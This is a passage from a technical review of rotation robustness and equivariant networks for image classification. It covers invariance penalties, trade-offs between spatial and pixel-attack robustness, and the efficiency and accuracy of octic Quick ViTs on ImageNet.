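| Training of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | Natural, first → final | Grid, first → final |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented, KL penalty | 89.33 → 89.19 | 73.50 → 73.32 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76 → 91.78 | 71.17 → 70.97 |
| Worst-of-10, squared distance | 90.53 → 90.53 | 77.06 → 77.06 |
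| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 90.41 → 90.31 | 77.47 → 76.61 |
| Gradient steps and originals, KL penalty | 89.98 → 89.82 | 78.93 → 78.79 |

The figures for SVHN and for G-ResNet44 stayed the same. None of the changes affects the main conclusions, but squared distance now does better than the KL penalty with worst-of-10, which is another reason not to rank the two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may often do better because it is an upper bound on the squared distance between probabilities. But they define the squared-distance penalty as a comparison of scores, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

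The first version also contains a likely copying error. One of its CIFAR-100 entries (89.82% natural, 78.89% on the grid) is identical to a CIFAR-10 result, including the error margins, and is far above every other CIFAR-100 figure.

The first abstract claimed no added computation, while the final paper more carefully claimed "minimal computational overhead". In the abstract on Yang and colleagues' conference proceedings page, however, the statement that robustness and natural accuracy don't conflict omits the words "in the infinite data limit", a condition on which the CIFAR-10 results depend.

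A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Yang and colleagues hadn't tested larger datasets such as ImageNet, and warned that results from two specialised datasets might be biased. The final version still uses only 32-pixel images and fairly small networks. In the MIT experiments, augmentation behaved differently on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the gains from the penalty may not carry over to larger datasets.

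### Equivariance and the penalty together

The ETH comparison used standard or augmented training for its equivariant networks, never the penalty. It left the combination to future work, and Wang and colleagues tested it three years later. They trained ResNet-34 networks with a squared-distance penalty, in an ordinary version and in versions with group convolutions, a spatial transformer or an equivariant transformer. The transformed copy was the worst of five rotations, from 0° to 60° clockwise in steps of 15°. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all test angles in the range at 15° intervals. These averages can't be compared with grid accuracy.

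| Network | ±60°, standard | ±60°, worst case and penalty | Full circle, standard | Full circle, worst case and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.4 | 71.1 | 31.2 | 52.8 |
| Group convolution | 38.5 | 73.8 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Spatial transformer | 45.9 | 62.9 | 32.1 | 42.7 |
| Equivariant transformer | 56.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 | 46.1 |

The combination of group convolution and penalty performed best, but only 2 to 3 points better than the ordinary network with the same training. For the equivariant transformer, always using the 60° rotation as the copy took less computation than the worst-case search and worked better, reaching 65.1% over ±60°.

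The group-convolution figures are a doubtful test of built-in symmetry. A classifier that is invariant to quarter turns has the same accuracy at 100° as at 10°, so its average over the full circle should be about as high as its average over ±60°. The full-circle average was 12 points lower without the penalty and 19 points lower with it, and the ordinary ResNet-34 had nearly the same gaps. The network evidently wasn't invariant to quarter turns. The cause may be its downsampling, its last layers or an error in the code. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the penalty would add to a network that is invariant.

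Wang and colleagues also compared six penalties on a ResNet-18, training with rotations of 0° and 60° only and testing on the worst of the five angles. On CIFAR-10, augmentation without a penalty reached 49.0%, squared distance reached 51.1%, and KL divergence reached 46.6% with a spread of 4.5 points between runs. The two-point gain from squared distance is far below the 13 points it added to random augmentation in the ETH experiments. A likely reason is that a penalty can only align the network's responses at angles used in training, which here did not include 15°, 30° or 45°.

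## Spatial robustness against robustness to pixel attacks

The MIT group found that training against pixel attacks gives little protection against rotations and shifts. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, argue that increasing either kind of robustness reduces the other. They measure spatial robustness as an average over random transformations, often with rotations drawn from the full circle, so none of their percentages is a grid accuracy.

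### A conflict built into the data

Their theorem concerns invented data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each "image" has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xₜ = 2cₜy/√d + noise with standard deviation 1, for t = 1, …, d

The cₜ form a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. The strong feature x₀ represents the centre pixel. A "rotation" leaves x₀ in place and cyclically shifts the weak features, by d/4 places for a quarter turn.

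With d = 10,000, the label moves each weak feature by only 0.02, far less than the noise. But a classifier can multiply each weak feature by its cₜ and add the results, which gives a signal of 200 and noise of about 100, so it is right about 97.7% of the time. Kamath and colleagues took the pattern from the theory of error-correcting codes so that its rotated versions differ in at least three-eighths of the places. The best classifier for upright data is therefore at most 85% accurate on data rotated to any other position.

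The pixel attack can change every feature by up to 4/√d, or 0.04 here. This is enough to turn a shift of 0.02 into −0.02, so that all the weak features point to the wrong label, but flipping x₀ would need a change of 2.

Write S for the accuracy after a random rotation and A for the accuracy under the pixel attack. Theorem 2 then amounts to

A ≤ 1 − S(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.75, the factor (1 − p)/p is one third, so a classifier with 90% spatial accuracy can have at most 70% accuracy under attack. Conversely, a classifier with 90% accuracy under attack can have at most 30% spatial accuracy.

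The proof uses pairs of images that look alike. When a +1 image has a misleading strong feature (x₀ = −1), the attack makes its weak features look like those of a −1 image too. The attacked image is then indistinguishable from an ordinary −1 image, so a classifier that labels the ordinary image correctly must mislabel the attacked one.

However, the 30% case can't arise. In this data a pixel attack can imitate any rotation, because rotating the pattern only changes the signs of some of the small shifts. Accuracy under attack therefore never exceeds spatial accuracy and, by the inequality, A can't exceed p, which is 75% here. The lower bound in Kamath and colleagues' supplement, *Supplementary Material: Can we have it all?*, also rules out this case, because with quarter turns, 90% accuracy under attack would require at least 67.5% spatial accuracy, more than the 30% limit.

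At p = 0.75, a classifier that uses only x₀ reaches 75% on both measures. By the theorem, a classifier with 90% spatial accuracy can reach at most 70% under attack, five points lower. That limit depends heavily on p, rising to 95% at p = 0.95 and falling to 26% at p = 0.55.

The theorem shows that a trade-off can come from the data themselves, in which case neither more training examples nor a larger network would remove it. It doesn't show that photographs are such data. For a photograph, there is no obvious way to measure p, the degree to which the label depends on features that a pixel attack can't alter. Rotating a real image also changes many pixel values by far more than a pixel attack is allowed to, whereas the theorem's rotations stay within the attack's limit. The theorem's rotations also form a full cycle, unlike tilts of up to 30°.

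### Wider rotations in training

Kamath and colleagues then trained ordinary CNNs, and equivalent networks that use Cohen and Welling's group convolutions, on randomly rotated images, widening the range of rotations from 0° to ±180° in steps of 30°. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test, which alters pixels in repeated gradient steps. They counted how many labels stayed the same under the attack and how many stayed the same under a random rotation.

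As the range of training rotations widened, the predictions of both ordinary CNNs and networks with group convolutions changed less often under rotation and more often under PGD. On MNIST, the ordinary CNN's accuracy under a strong pixel attack fell from around 65% when trained without rotations to 20% when trained on the full circle. The average distance from a test image to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to below 4. For a VGG16 trained on the full circle on CIFAR-10, pixel changes of at most 2/255 lowered the share of unchanged labels by more than 50%.

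Conversely, networks trained against stronger pixel attacks kept fewer labels unchanged under random rotations and shifts. Kamath and colleagues only plot this decline, but they also report accuracies for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The table gives these accuracies, in per cent, under random rotations over the full circle and under pixel attacks of up to 8/255. "Curriculum" is their own method, explained below.

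| Training | Natural | Random rotation | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.89 | 33.99 | 0.05 |
| Rotations | 85.00 | 83.78 | 0.00 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
| Both together | 54.60 | 53.69 | 32.79 |
| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.46 | 83.99 | 0.00 |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.03 | 33.19 | 45.80 |
| Curriculum | 64.96 | 61.41 | 36.01 |
| Rotations, then curriculum | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

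The trade-off looks less symmetrical in these figures than in the curves. Training against pixel attacks lowered accuracy on rotated images by only 0.9 points, although natural accuracy fell by almost 13. The drop on rotated images was small because the standard network had little robustness to rotation in the first place. It also had no robustness to pixel changes of 8/255, so the harm from rotation training is visible only under weaker pixel attacks.

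Combining the two kinds of training reduced accuracy much more. Adding rotations to pixel-attack training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and natural accuracy by 25. Of the upright images that the network classified correctly, 60% were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 56% without rotations. So the network had become worse at recognising objects in general, but the images it still recognised were no easier to attack. This comparison somewhat favours the network trained with rotations, because the images it classifies correctly are probably the easier ones.

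A ResNet18 with the same combined training had a natural accuracy of 65.30%, almost 11 points above the VGG16, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the choice of network. But in the supplement, doubling the width of every hidden layer of a fully connected network changed its accuracies under combined training by at most about a point.

### Raising the difficulty in steps

Training a network for one kind of robustness and then the other doesn't produce both, because the second stage erases the gains from the first. A network trained on pixel attacks and then on rotations ended with 0% accuracy under pixel attack. A network trained in the reverse order lost its gain on rotated images.

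Kamath and colleagues' remedy, which they call CuSP, is a form of curriculum learning, in which the examples get harder as training goes on:

1. Start with random rotations of up to 120° and pixel attacks of up to 2/255.
2. Rotate each training image at random, attack the rotated image with PGD, and train on the result.
3. When the learning rate drops, widen the rotations to 150° and strengthen the attacks to 4/255.
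4. At the next drop, go to 180° and 8/255.

Compared with training on both at full strength from the start, the curriculum raised VGG16's natural accuracy by 10 points, its accuracy on rotated images by 8 and its accuracy under attack by 3. Starting from a network already trained on rotations gave slightly larger gains.

Two further runs gradually increased either attack strength or rotation range, keeping the other at its maximum throughout. When the pixel attacks gradually strengthened, the network reached 62.17% accuracy on natural images, 61.07% on rotated images and 33.63% under pixel attack. When the rotations gradually widened, the corresponding figures were 58.08%, 55.54% and 35.57%. Gradually strengthening the attacks therefore helped recognition most, while gradually widening the rotations did more for pixel robustness.

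The researchers describe the results as close to Pareto-optimal. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network is better on one measure without being worse on another. They claim that the curriculum consistently outperforms the alternatives, but on CIFAR-100 it was better than one alternative on rotated images and worse under attack. A ResNet18 trained with the curriculum reached 48.64% accuracy on rotated images and 17.13% under attack, while one trained first on pixel attacks and then on both together reached 44.19% and 20.03%. No version of the curriculum came near the accuracy of the specialised networks on the tests they were trained for.

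### Worst-case rotations and combined attacks

Tramèr and Boneh had already reported a trade-off between robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to worst-case rotations and shifts in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). Their model of the problem, as described in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022), also has one strong feature and many weak ones, but a rotation swaps the strong feature with a weak one. A classifier that relies on the strong feature being in its usual place withstands a pixel attack but fails after the swap. The swap barely affects a classifier that adds up the weak features, but a pixel attack can reverse them all.

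An attacker can also combine the two, rotating the picture first and then changing its pixels. Tramèr and Boneh studied combinations in which the attacker divides one budget between the two changes, for example using half the allowed angle and half the allowed pixel change. Rowe and colleagues give the attacker the full range of both, since people can't see the added pixel changes.

They prove that no linear classifier in this model can then do better than chance, even though one can exceed 99% accuracy on untouched data. Suppose there are 800 features and a rotation can move the strong one to any of 100 places. The classifier has to give all 100 places equal weight, because the attacker would otherwise move the strong feature to the place with the least weight. The strong feature then contributes at most 1 towards the right label. After the pixel attack, the other 99 features each contribute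 about 0.035 towards the wrong label, or 3.5 in total. The result doesn't apply to deep networks, since they can learn to search for the strong feature.

Rowe and colleagues trained a large network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose loss penalises changes in the output under attack, much as Yang and colleagues' penalty does. They tested spatial robustness on a grid of 300 rotations and shifts within ±30° and ±3 pixels. For pixel robustness, they used Adaptive AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). The table gives accuracy in per cent and training time on one V100 graphics card.

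| Attacks in training | Natural | Grid | Pixel attack | Combined attack | Training time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.68 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3:09 |
| Pixel | 84.92 | 18.51 | 53.01 | 3.52 | 35:25 |
| Spatial (worst-of-10) | 94.91 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21:12 |
| The worse of the two for each image | 84.72 | 77.39 | 50.66 | 14.25 | 49:36 |
| Combined | 82.77 | 68.01 | 39.84 | 19.40 | 47:28 |
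| Random choice of pixel, spatial or combined | 83.65 | 76.01 | 49.45 | 35.33 | 30:21 |

Training on pixel attacks alone lowered grid accuracy by 7 points, which fits the trade-off. But training on the worse of the two attacks raised grid accuracy to 77.39%, with accuracy under pixel attack only 2.4 points lower and natural accuracy 0.2 points lower than after training on pixel attacks alone. One network can therefore have most of both kinds of robustness within ±30° of rotation. Its natural accuracy is 10 points below that of the spatially trained network, but the network trained on pixel attacks alone has almost the same deficit.

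Kamath and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy under attack. This may be because they rotated images over the full circle, used smaller networks and trained only on rotated images, whereas the natural part of Rowe and colleagues' loss always used the upright originals. TRADES doesn't explain the difference, because Kamath and colleagues tried it too, and their VGG16 still lost 17 points under attack when they added full rotations. I think the range of rotation matters most, since a network that must recognise upside-down trucks has a harder task than one that sees only tilted ones, but no one has varied these conditions separately.

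Robustness to each attack separately gave little protection against the two together. The network trained on whichever attack was worse for each image fell to 14.25% accuracy under the combined attack. Surprisingly, the network trained on combined attacks did worse under them (19.40%) than the one that alternated at random among pixel, spatial and combined attacks (35.33%). Alternating also took less time, because a third of the images needed no pixel attack and a third needed no spatial search. Even 35.33% may overstate robustness, because the attacker picked the worst rotation first and then the worst pixel change for that rotation. Another rotation might have left the image more vulnerable to the pixel attack.

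The conflict may also be limited to transformations of the whole image. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained networks on increasingly strong pixel attacks. Accuracy tended to fall under attacks that rotate, shift or stretch the whole image, but rose steadily under attacks that warp it locally. They suggest that pixel-attack training makes a network rely more on overall shape and less on fine texture, which local warping disturbs. However, their rotation attack uses gradients to search for the worst angle, and the MIT group had found that such searches often miss it. Sun and colleagues also propose a training method that treats natural accuracy and each kind of robustness as separate goals and seeks a Pareto-optimal balance among them.

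### Pixel robustness from equivariant layers

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report that built-in symmetry makes networks much more robust to pixel attacks without any adversarial training. They tested four designs with 4 and 10 layers:

- The parallel design replaces the first convolution with separate branches, one ordinary and one equivariant to quarter turns. A third branch, in some versions, processes the image at several sizes. The network joins the branches' feature maps and continues with ordinary convolutions.
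- The weighted design adds up the three branches with learned weights.
- The cascaded design applies ordinary and equivariant layers one after another.
- The fully equivariant design uses group convolutions for quarter turns throughout.

Among the first three, the parallel design did best on clean images. On CIFAR-100 with pixel changes of up to 0.01, the baseline CNN reached 2.49% accuracy under PGD. The parallel network reached 21.34% with the scale branch, 24.72% with the rotation branch and 29.62% with both. With changes of up to 0.04, even the version with both branches fell to 6.04%.

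The fully equivariant network did far better. The next table compares percentages for its 10-layer version on CIFAR-10 with those for an ordinary CNN trained on PGD attacks. FGSM is a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step.

| Limit on pixel change | CNN trained on attacks, PGD | Equivariant, PGD | Equivariant, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0 | 64.96 | 73.01 |
| 0.03 | 54.0 | 52.37 | 67.09 |
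| 0.05 | 42.1 | 37.80 | 60.23 |

An accuracy of 52% at an attack strength of 0.03 would be remarkable for a network never trained on attacked images. Kamath and colleagues' standard VGG16 scored 0.05% at about the same strength, and pixel attacks defeated both equivariant and ordinary networks in Dumont and colleagues' tests.

The attacks may have been too weak. PGD can fail because the gradient points in the wrong direction, even when a harmful pixel change exists nearby. The usual checks are to run PGD for many more steps and to try attacks that adapt to the network or don't need gradients. The 2025 paper uses only FGSM and PGD and doesn't state the number of PGD steps. Kamath and colleagues did test more steps, and accuracy for their network trained on pixel attacks fell only from 45.05% with 10 steps to 43.27% with 100. Switching to a stronger attack can lower accuracy much more. One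 of Rowe and colleagues' MNIST networks had 49.16% accuracy under a combined attack that included PGD, and 21.97% when Adaptive AutoAttack replaced PGD.

Another result in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* raises doubts. The researchers repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar defects. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the baseline averaged 7.28% and the parallel network with a rotation branch 13.59%. The version with both branches averaged only 2.95%, although it had been the most robust of the parallel networks on clean images. Even when only the brightness was changed, it scored 8.38%, against 14.79% for the baseline, so its robustness on clean images is of little practical use.

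The paper's theory doesn't explain a large gain either. It estimates the smallest pixel change that would make the network misclassify an image by taking the margin by which the right class outscores the others and dividing it by the fastest rate at which pixel changes can reduce that margin. If the margin is 2 and falls by at most 10 per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label. The theorem shows that this rate is the same for an image and its quarter-turn rotations. An equivariant network is therefore equally robust in all four orientations, but that level of robustness could be low.

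A second theorem concerns small changes along the direction of the symmetry. Quarter turns have no such direction, because the four versions of an image are separate points. The argument that averaging over orientations smooths the gradient is more plausible. If the four orientations gave unrelated gradients of equal length, their average would be half as long. That could make a network somewhat more robust, though probably less than adversarial training would.

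Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons. Kamath and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and widened the range of rotations in training, while Wang, Uddin and colleagues changed the architecture and didn't test rotated images. Equivariant layers might make a network more robust to pixel attacks, and training on wider rotations might then reduce that robustness. The evidence for the second effect is stronger because it appears across several datasets and kinds of network. The 52% result behind the first effect still needs to be confirmed with more PGD steps and an adaptive attack, which other researchers could run using the published code.

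## Quick ViTs: rotation equivariance that lowers computing cost

A group convolution needs at least as much arithmetic as an ordinary convolution of the same width, but *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025, first posted as *Octic Vision Transformers*) presents vision transformers in which symmetry reduces the arithmetic. One version is exactly invariant to quarter turns and mirror flips. Its larger models run about 15% faster than the ordinary ViTs they replace, with about the same accuracy on ImageNet.

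### Sorting features by symmetry

*Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) had introduced the method for horizontal mirroring alone. Suppose a filter gives a response of 5 on part of an image and the filter's mirrored copy gives 3. Mirroring the image swaps the two responses, so their sum stays at 8 and their difference changes from 2 to −2. The network stores these sums and differences instead of the original responses, and every equivariant layer keeps the two types separate.

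This saves arithmetic in the linear layers, which multiply the features by a matrix of weights. An output of the sum type must not change when the image is mirrored. Any contribution from a difference would change sign, so the weight from a difference to a sum must be zero. For the same reason, no sum can contribute to an output of the difference type. A matrix with C inputs and C outputs is therefore block-diagonal, with two blocks of C/2 inputs and outputs each and zeros everywhere else. The software skips the zeros and does half the multiplications.

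Quarter turns add more types. In the earlier example of group convolution, the four orientations of a filter gave the responses 7, 12, 4 and 1, which became 1, 7, 12 and 4 after the patch turned. They combine as follows:

| Combination | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four | 24 | 24 |
| First − second + third − fourth | −2 | 2 |
| First − third, and second − fourth | (3, 11) | (−11, 3) |

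The sum stays the same, the alternating sum changes sign, and the last two numbers turn together like an arrow on a page.

For the octic group, mirrored copies of the filter bring the number of responses to eight. These combine into four single numbers and two pairs. One of the single numbers never changes. Another changes sign under a horizontal flip, a third under a quarter turn, and the fourth under either. The two pairs behave like arrows. By Schur's lemma, a theorem about groups, an equivariant linear layer can't mix the types, so a layer from eight numbers to eight needs very few weights:

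| Part of the layer | Weights | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Four single numbers | 4 | 4 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 8 |
| Whole octic layer | 8 | 12 |
| Ordinary layer | 64 | 64 |

Each of the two output pairs is a mixture of the two input pairs, which takes 2 × 2 = 4 weights. Both numbers in a pair must share a weight for the output to turn like an arrow, so each weight is used in two multiplications. The octic layer thus has 8 times fewer weights and needs 64/12 = 5.33 times fewer multiplications. ViT-H, the largest network the researchers trained, has 1,280 channels, or 160 sets of eight. A square linear layer of that width needs 1,638,400 multiplications per patch in ordinary form and 307,200 in octic form.

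Weiler and Cesa's steerable networks also sort features by symmetry type, but Bökman and colleagues point out that they run on ordinary convolution software, which doesn't take advantage of the filters' structure.

### The rest of the transformer

Attention compares two patches by multiplying their features and adding up the products. The result stays the same if a flip changes the sign of a feature in both patches, or if two feature vectors rotate together. Attention therefore needs no redesign, but activation functions such as ReLU do because they treat positive and negative values differently. The network converts the features back to the eight original responses, applies the activation function to each, and then converts the results into features again.

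At a width of 1,024 channels, this extra computation lengthened the activation step only from 156 to 159 microseconds. The whole octic block, including its two linear layers, took 471 microseconds, compared with 1,053 for the ordinary block. At 256 channels, however, the octic block was slower (142 against 128 microseconds).

The learned position codes must also preserve the symmetry. When a quarter turn moves one patch position to another, the code at the second position must be the turned version of the code at the first.

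In the trained networks, only the first half of the blocks are octic, and the rest are ordinary transformer blocks. Before the ordinary blocks, the invariant version replaces each number that can change sign with its absolute value and each pair with its length, so (3, 11) and (−11, 3) both become 11.4. The hybrid version feeds the features into the ordinary blocks unchanged, which breaks the symmetry.

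### Why the speed gain is smaller than the FLOP saving

The researchers timed single linear layers on an A100 graphics card, using batches of 64 images with 196 patches each.

| Channels in → out | Number format | Ordinary (ms) | Octic (ms) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 → 4,096 | 16-bit | 0.47 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| 8,192 → 32,768 | 16-bit | 24 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,024 → 4,096 | 32-bit | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
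| 8,192 → 32,768 | 32-bit | 360 | 67 | 5.33 |

Only the last row has the full saving. The processor also has to fetch inputs and weights from memory and write the outputs back, and the octic layer hardly reduces that traffic. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs per byte moved. For B patches, C input channels, F output channels and P bytes per number, an ordinary layer has an intensity of

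2BCF / P(BC + CF + BF)

where the terms in the brackets count the inputs, the weights and the outputs. In the first row of the table, the weights are only 6% of the numbers moved. With an eighth of the weights, the octic layer still moves 95% as much data but does only 19% of the arithmetic. Its intensity falls from about 770 to about 150 FLOPs per byte. With 16-bit numbers, an A100 needs at least 156 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so memory holds the octic layer back.

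The speed-up gets closer to 5.33 with wider layers or 32-bit numbers. Wider layers do more arithmetic for each number they move. The A100 is much slower at 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so a layer needs only 10 FLOPs per byte for arithmetic, rather than memory traffic, to limit its speed. However, networks today normally run with 16-bit numbers.

Octic layers speed up a whole network less than they speed up its linear layers, because attention and other steps also take time. With octic layers in every block, ViT-H needs 4.58 times fewer FLOPs and processes 1.47 times as many images per second. The speed-up grows to 3.54 times for an architecture with 22 billion weights, which the researchers timed but did not train. Using octic layers in every block also lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy to 79.5%, almost five points below the ordinary version, so the researchers settled on using them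 in half the blocks.

Small networks may not benefit from equivariance at all. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, the mirror-equivariant ViT-S needed 45% fewer FLOPs than the ordinary version but processed fewer images per second (6,565 versus 7,174), and its training failed to converge.

### Accuracy and throughput on ImageNet

*Quick ViTs* uses two established training recipes. The first, DeiT III, trains on labelled images. The table includes the mirror-only hybrids from the earlier work. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in points, when every validation image undergoes a random 90° rotation. GFLOPs here are billions of multiply-add pairs per image.

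| Network | Weights (millions) | GFLOPs | Images/s | Accuracy (%) | Change on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | 167.8 | 569 | 84.6 | −12.6 |
| Mirror-only hybrid | 474 | 127.4 | 640 | 85.0 | −13.4 |
| Octic, invariant | 362 | 104.0 | 657 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| Octic, hybrid | 356 | 102.3 | 660 | 85.0 | −13.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 61.9 | 1,421 | 84.2 | −13.4 |
| Mirror-only hybrid | 228 | 46.9 | 1,610 | 84.5 | −13.9 |
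| Octic, invariant | 176 | 38.5 | 1,618 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| Octic, hybrid | 171 | 37.7 | 1,615 | 84.5 | −13.6 |

For ViT-H, the invariant network uses 38% fewer FLOPs and has 15% higher throughput. Peak memory falls from 3,285 to 2,249 MB. Training is also 15% faster, so the symmetry makes both training and inference more efficient in these networks.

Mirror symmetry alone provides most of the extra speed. Switching from the mirror-only hybrid to the octic one cuts ViT-L's FLOPs by a further 20% but adds only five images per second. A user who never expects sideways images therefore gains little from adding quarter-turn symmetry at this size.

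The invariant networks' accuracies differ from the baselines' by 0.1 and 0.2 points in opposite directions, and these differences are about the size of the sampling error on 50,000 validation images. The hybrids beat the baselines by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is still a small margin. The researchers trained only their own octic networks with this recipe and took the baseline accuracies from earlier papers. They didn't retune the recipe for the new layers, which if anything favours the baselines.

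To test whether a network with smaller weight matrices would do just as well without symmetry, the researchers trained a ViT-B hybrid that did not have to be equivariant. Its first layer could learn any filters, while the later layers kept their blocks. It reached 82.4%, compared with 83.0% for the equivariant version, so the symmetry seems to contribute something beyond the smaller matrices.

### Features learned without labels

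The second recipe, DINOv2, trains a network to produce useful image features without labels. The researchers then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them, either for whole images or for each patch. The patch predictions form a segmentation, which they scored by its average overlap with the true regions. This time they trained the baselines themselves. ADE20K contains photographs of whole scenes in 150 categories, and VOC has fewer kinds of object.

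| Network | GFLOPs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K overlap (%) | VOC overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/16 | 127.7 | 81.7 | 34.7 | 70.7 |
| Invariant | 77.7 | 81.9 | 33.9 | 70.6 |
| Hybrid | 77.5 | 82.2 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 61.9 | 80.9 | 33.2 | 69.1 |
| Invariant | 38.5 | 81.2 | 32.6 | 70.0 |
| Hybrid | 37.7 | 81.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

The hybrids match or beat the baselines throughout. The invariant networks do worse on ADE20K, by 0.8 and 0.6 points, and ViT-H's deficit on that dataset grows to 1.4 points when a nearest-neighbour classifier replaces the linear one. A likely reason is that scenes have a top and a bottom, so a pale, smooth patch is more likely to be ceiling near the top of the picture and floor near the bottom. A network that treats all four orientations alike can't rely on this cue directly. It has to infer which way is up from the rest of the scene, after half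 its blocks have discarded the direction of each feature.

### Why late layers do better without the symmetry

The hybrids' small lead on ImageNet fits the same explanation. Orientation is a useful clue for the late layers, which recognise whole objects. Weiler and Cesa's network for upright digits also improved when they dropped the symmetry after its fifth layer.

Bökman and colleagues argue that hard-coding a symmetry does a network little harm if it would have learned the symmetry anyway. This is plausible for mirroring, since a mirrored dog is as common as the original and standard training includes flips. It is less convincing for quarter turns, because training does little to make a network treat an upright dog and a sideways one alike, except in the early layers. Even for mirroring, they note that the best proportion of sums to differences is unknown, and that ordinary classifiers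 often learn more features that mirroring leaves unchanged.

The hybrid is more accurate but has no robustness to rotation. It loses 13.4 points on the rotated images, slightly more than the ordinary ViT-H, despite its 16 equivariant blocks. Even one ordinary block after them removes the guarantee of equivariance. The hybrid is therefore better suited to upright photographs, and the invariant version to pictures that may be sideways or upside down.

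Even then, ordinary training may be enough if the data already contain every orientation. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-L on microscope images of blood and bone-marrow cells, which have no upright position. The invariant version did better on most measures, but rotating the test images hardly affected the ordinary network.

### Angles and shifts outside the group

The zero drop in the table follows from the design and confirms that the code works. It applies only to transformations in the group. If all four orientations, including upright, were equally likely in the test, the ordinary ViT-H lost about 17 points on the images that were actually rotated. The drops for the ordinary networks come from public versions trained for 800 epochs, twice as long as the versions whose upright accuracy is listed beside them.

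Under 45° rotations, ViT-H/16 lost 13.1 points, the hybrid 13.5 and the invariant network only 5.4. The network's invariance does not guarantee this advantage, because the octic group does not include 45° rotations. Perhaps the advantage arises because training the invariant network on upright images has the same effect as also training it on sideways ones. A 45° tilt would then fall midway between two trained orientations, whereas for the ordinary network it lies beyond the only one.

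If that is the reason, the advantage should shrink for small tilts, because at 10° the nearest familiar orientation is 10° away for both networks. The paper reports no results for angles below 45°, so we can't tell from it how a Quick ViT would handle images from a slightly crooked camera. On CIFAR-10, built-in equivariance to quarter turns did little against the ±30° grid until Yang and colleagues added augmentation. Rotation augmentation or an invariance penalty could also be added to a Quick ViT, but the paper reports no experiments with either.

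The positional encodings still break shift equivariance, so the model would need additional fixes for shifts, such as those in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*.

The throughput figures also don't show how long one image takes. They come from batches of 64, in which the weights are a small part of the memory traffic. With a single image of 196 patches, the weights make up 84% of the numbers that a 1,280-to-5,120 layer has to move, and by the same formula the octic version moves only 27% as much data. Single-image latency might therefore improve more than throughput does. But the octic layer also replaces one large matrix product with five smaller ones, each of which takes time to start, so only a measurement on the intended hardware would show whether latency improves more.

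### Equivariance at scale

*Quick ViTs* presents its results as evidence that equivariance can matter at scale. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested the common view that built-in symmetry helps when data are scarce, but that a large enough ordinary network learns the symmetry by itself. They used simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fell and collided, and the networks predicted the position of every corner of every object at the next time step. The equivariant transformer had built-in symmetry under all three-dimensional rotations, reflections and shifts.

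At each training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary transformer. In the fitted curves, the transformer's error was about 2.3 times as large at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as large at the largest, but the uncertainty is too great to tell whether the advantage shrinks. When data were scarce, the equivariant network's advantage was much larger, but augmentation closed that gap if training repeated the same examples thousands of times.

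Brehmer and colleagues compared theoretical FLOPs, but two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in real training time. Their equivariant code used the hardware less fully and performed about 61 FLOPs per weight for each input element during training, compared with 6 for the ordinary transformer. Quick ViTs avoid most of this extra arithmetic, since an octic layer does only 1.5 times as much per weight as an ordinary one.

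The rigid-body result probably doesn't carry over to photographs. Rotating a simulated scene, including the direction of gravity, rotates the correct answer by exactly the same amount, and no angle requires interpolation because the inputs are coordinates. Photographs are mostly upright, and they consist of pixels, which need interpolation at most angles. Spinner (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, reports a similar condition in particle physics, where networks with the symmetry of special relativity outperformed standard transformers provided geometric features were relevant to the task.

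On photographs, models with octic layers keep their accuracy at sizes up to ViT-H when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. They have not been tested on the far larger datasets used to train current general-purpose backbones.

### Other equivariant backbones from 2026

Other recent designs build in the same symmetries without aiming for the same savings. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes both ViT and Swin, a transformer with local attention windows, equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. Its linear layers share weights between orientations but still multiply by the full matrix, so at equal width the network has fewer weights and does no less arithmetic in those layers.

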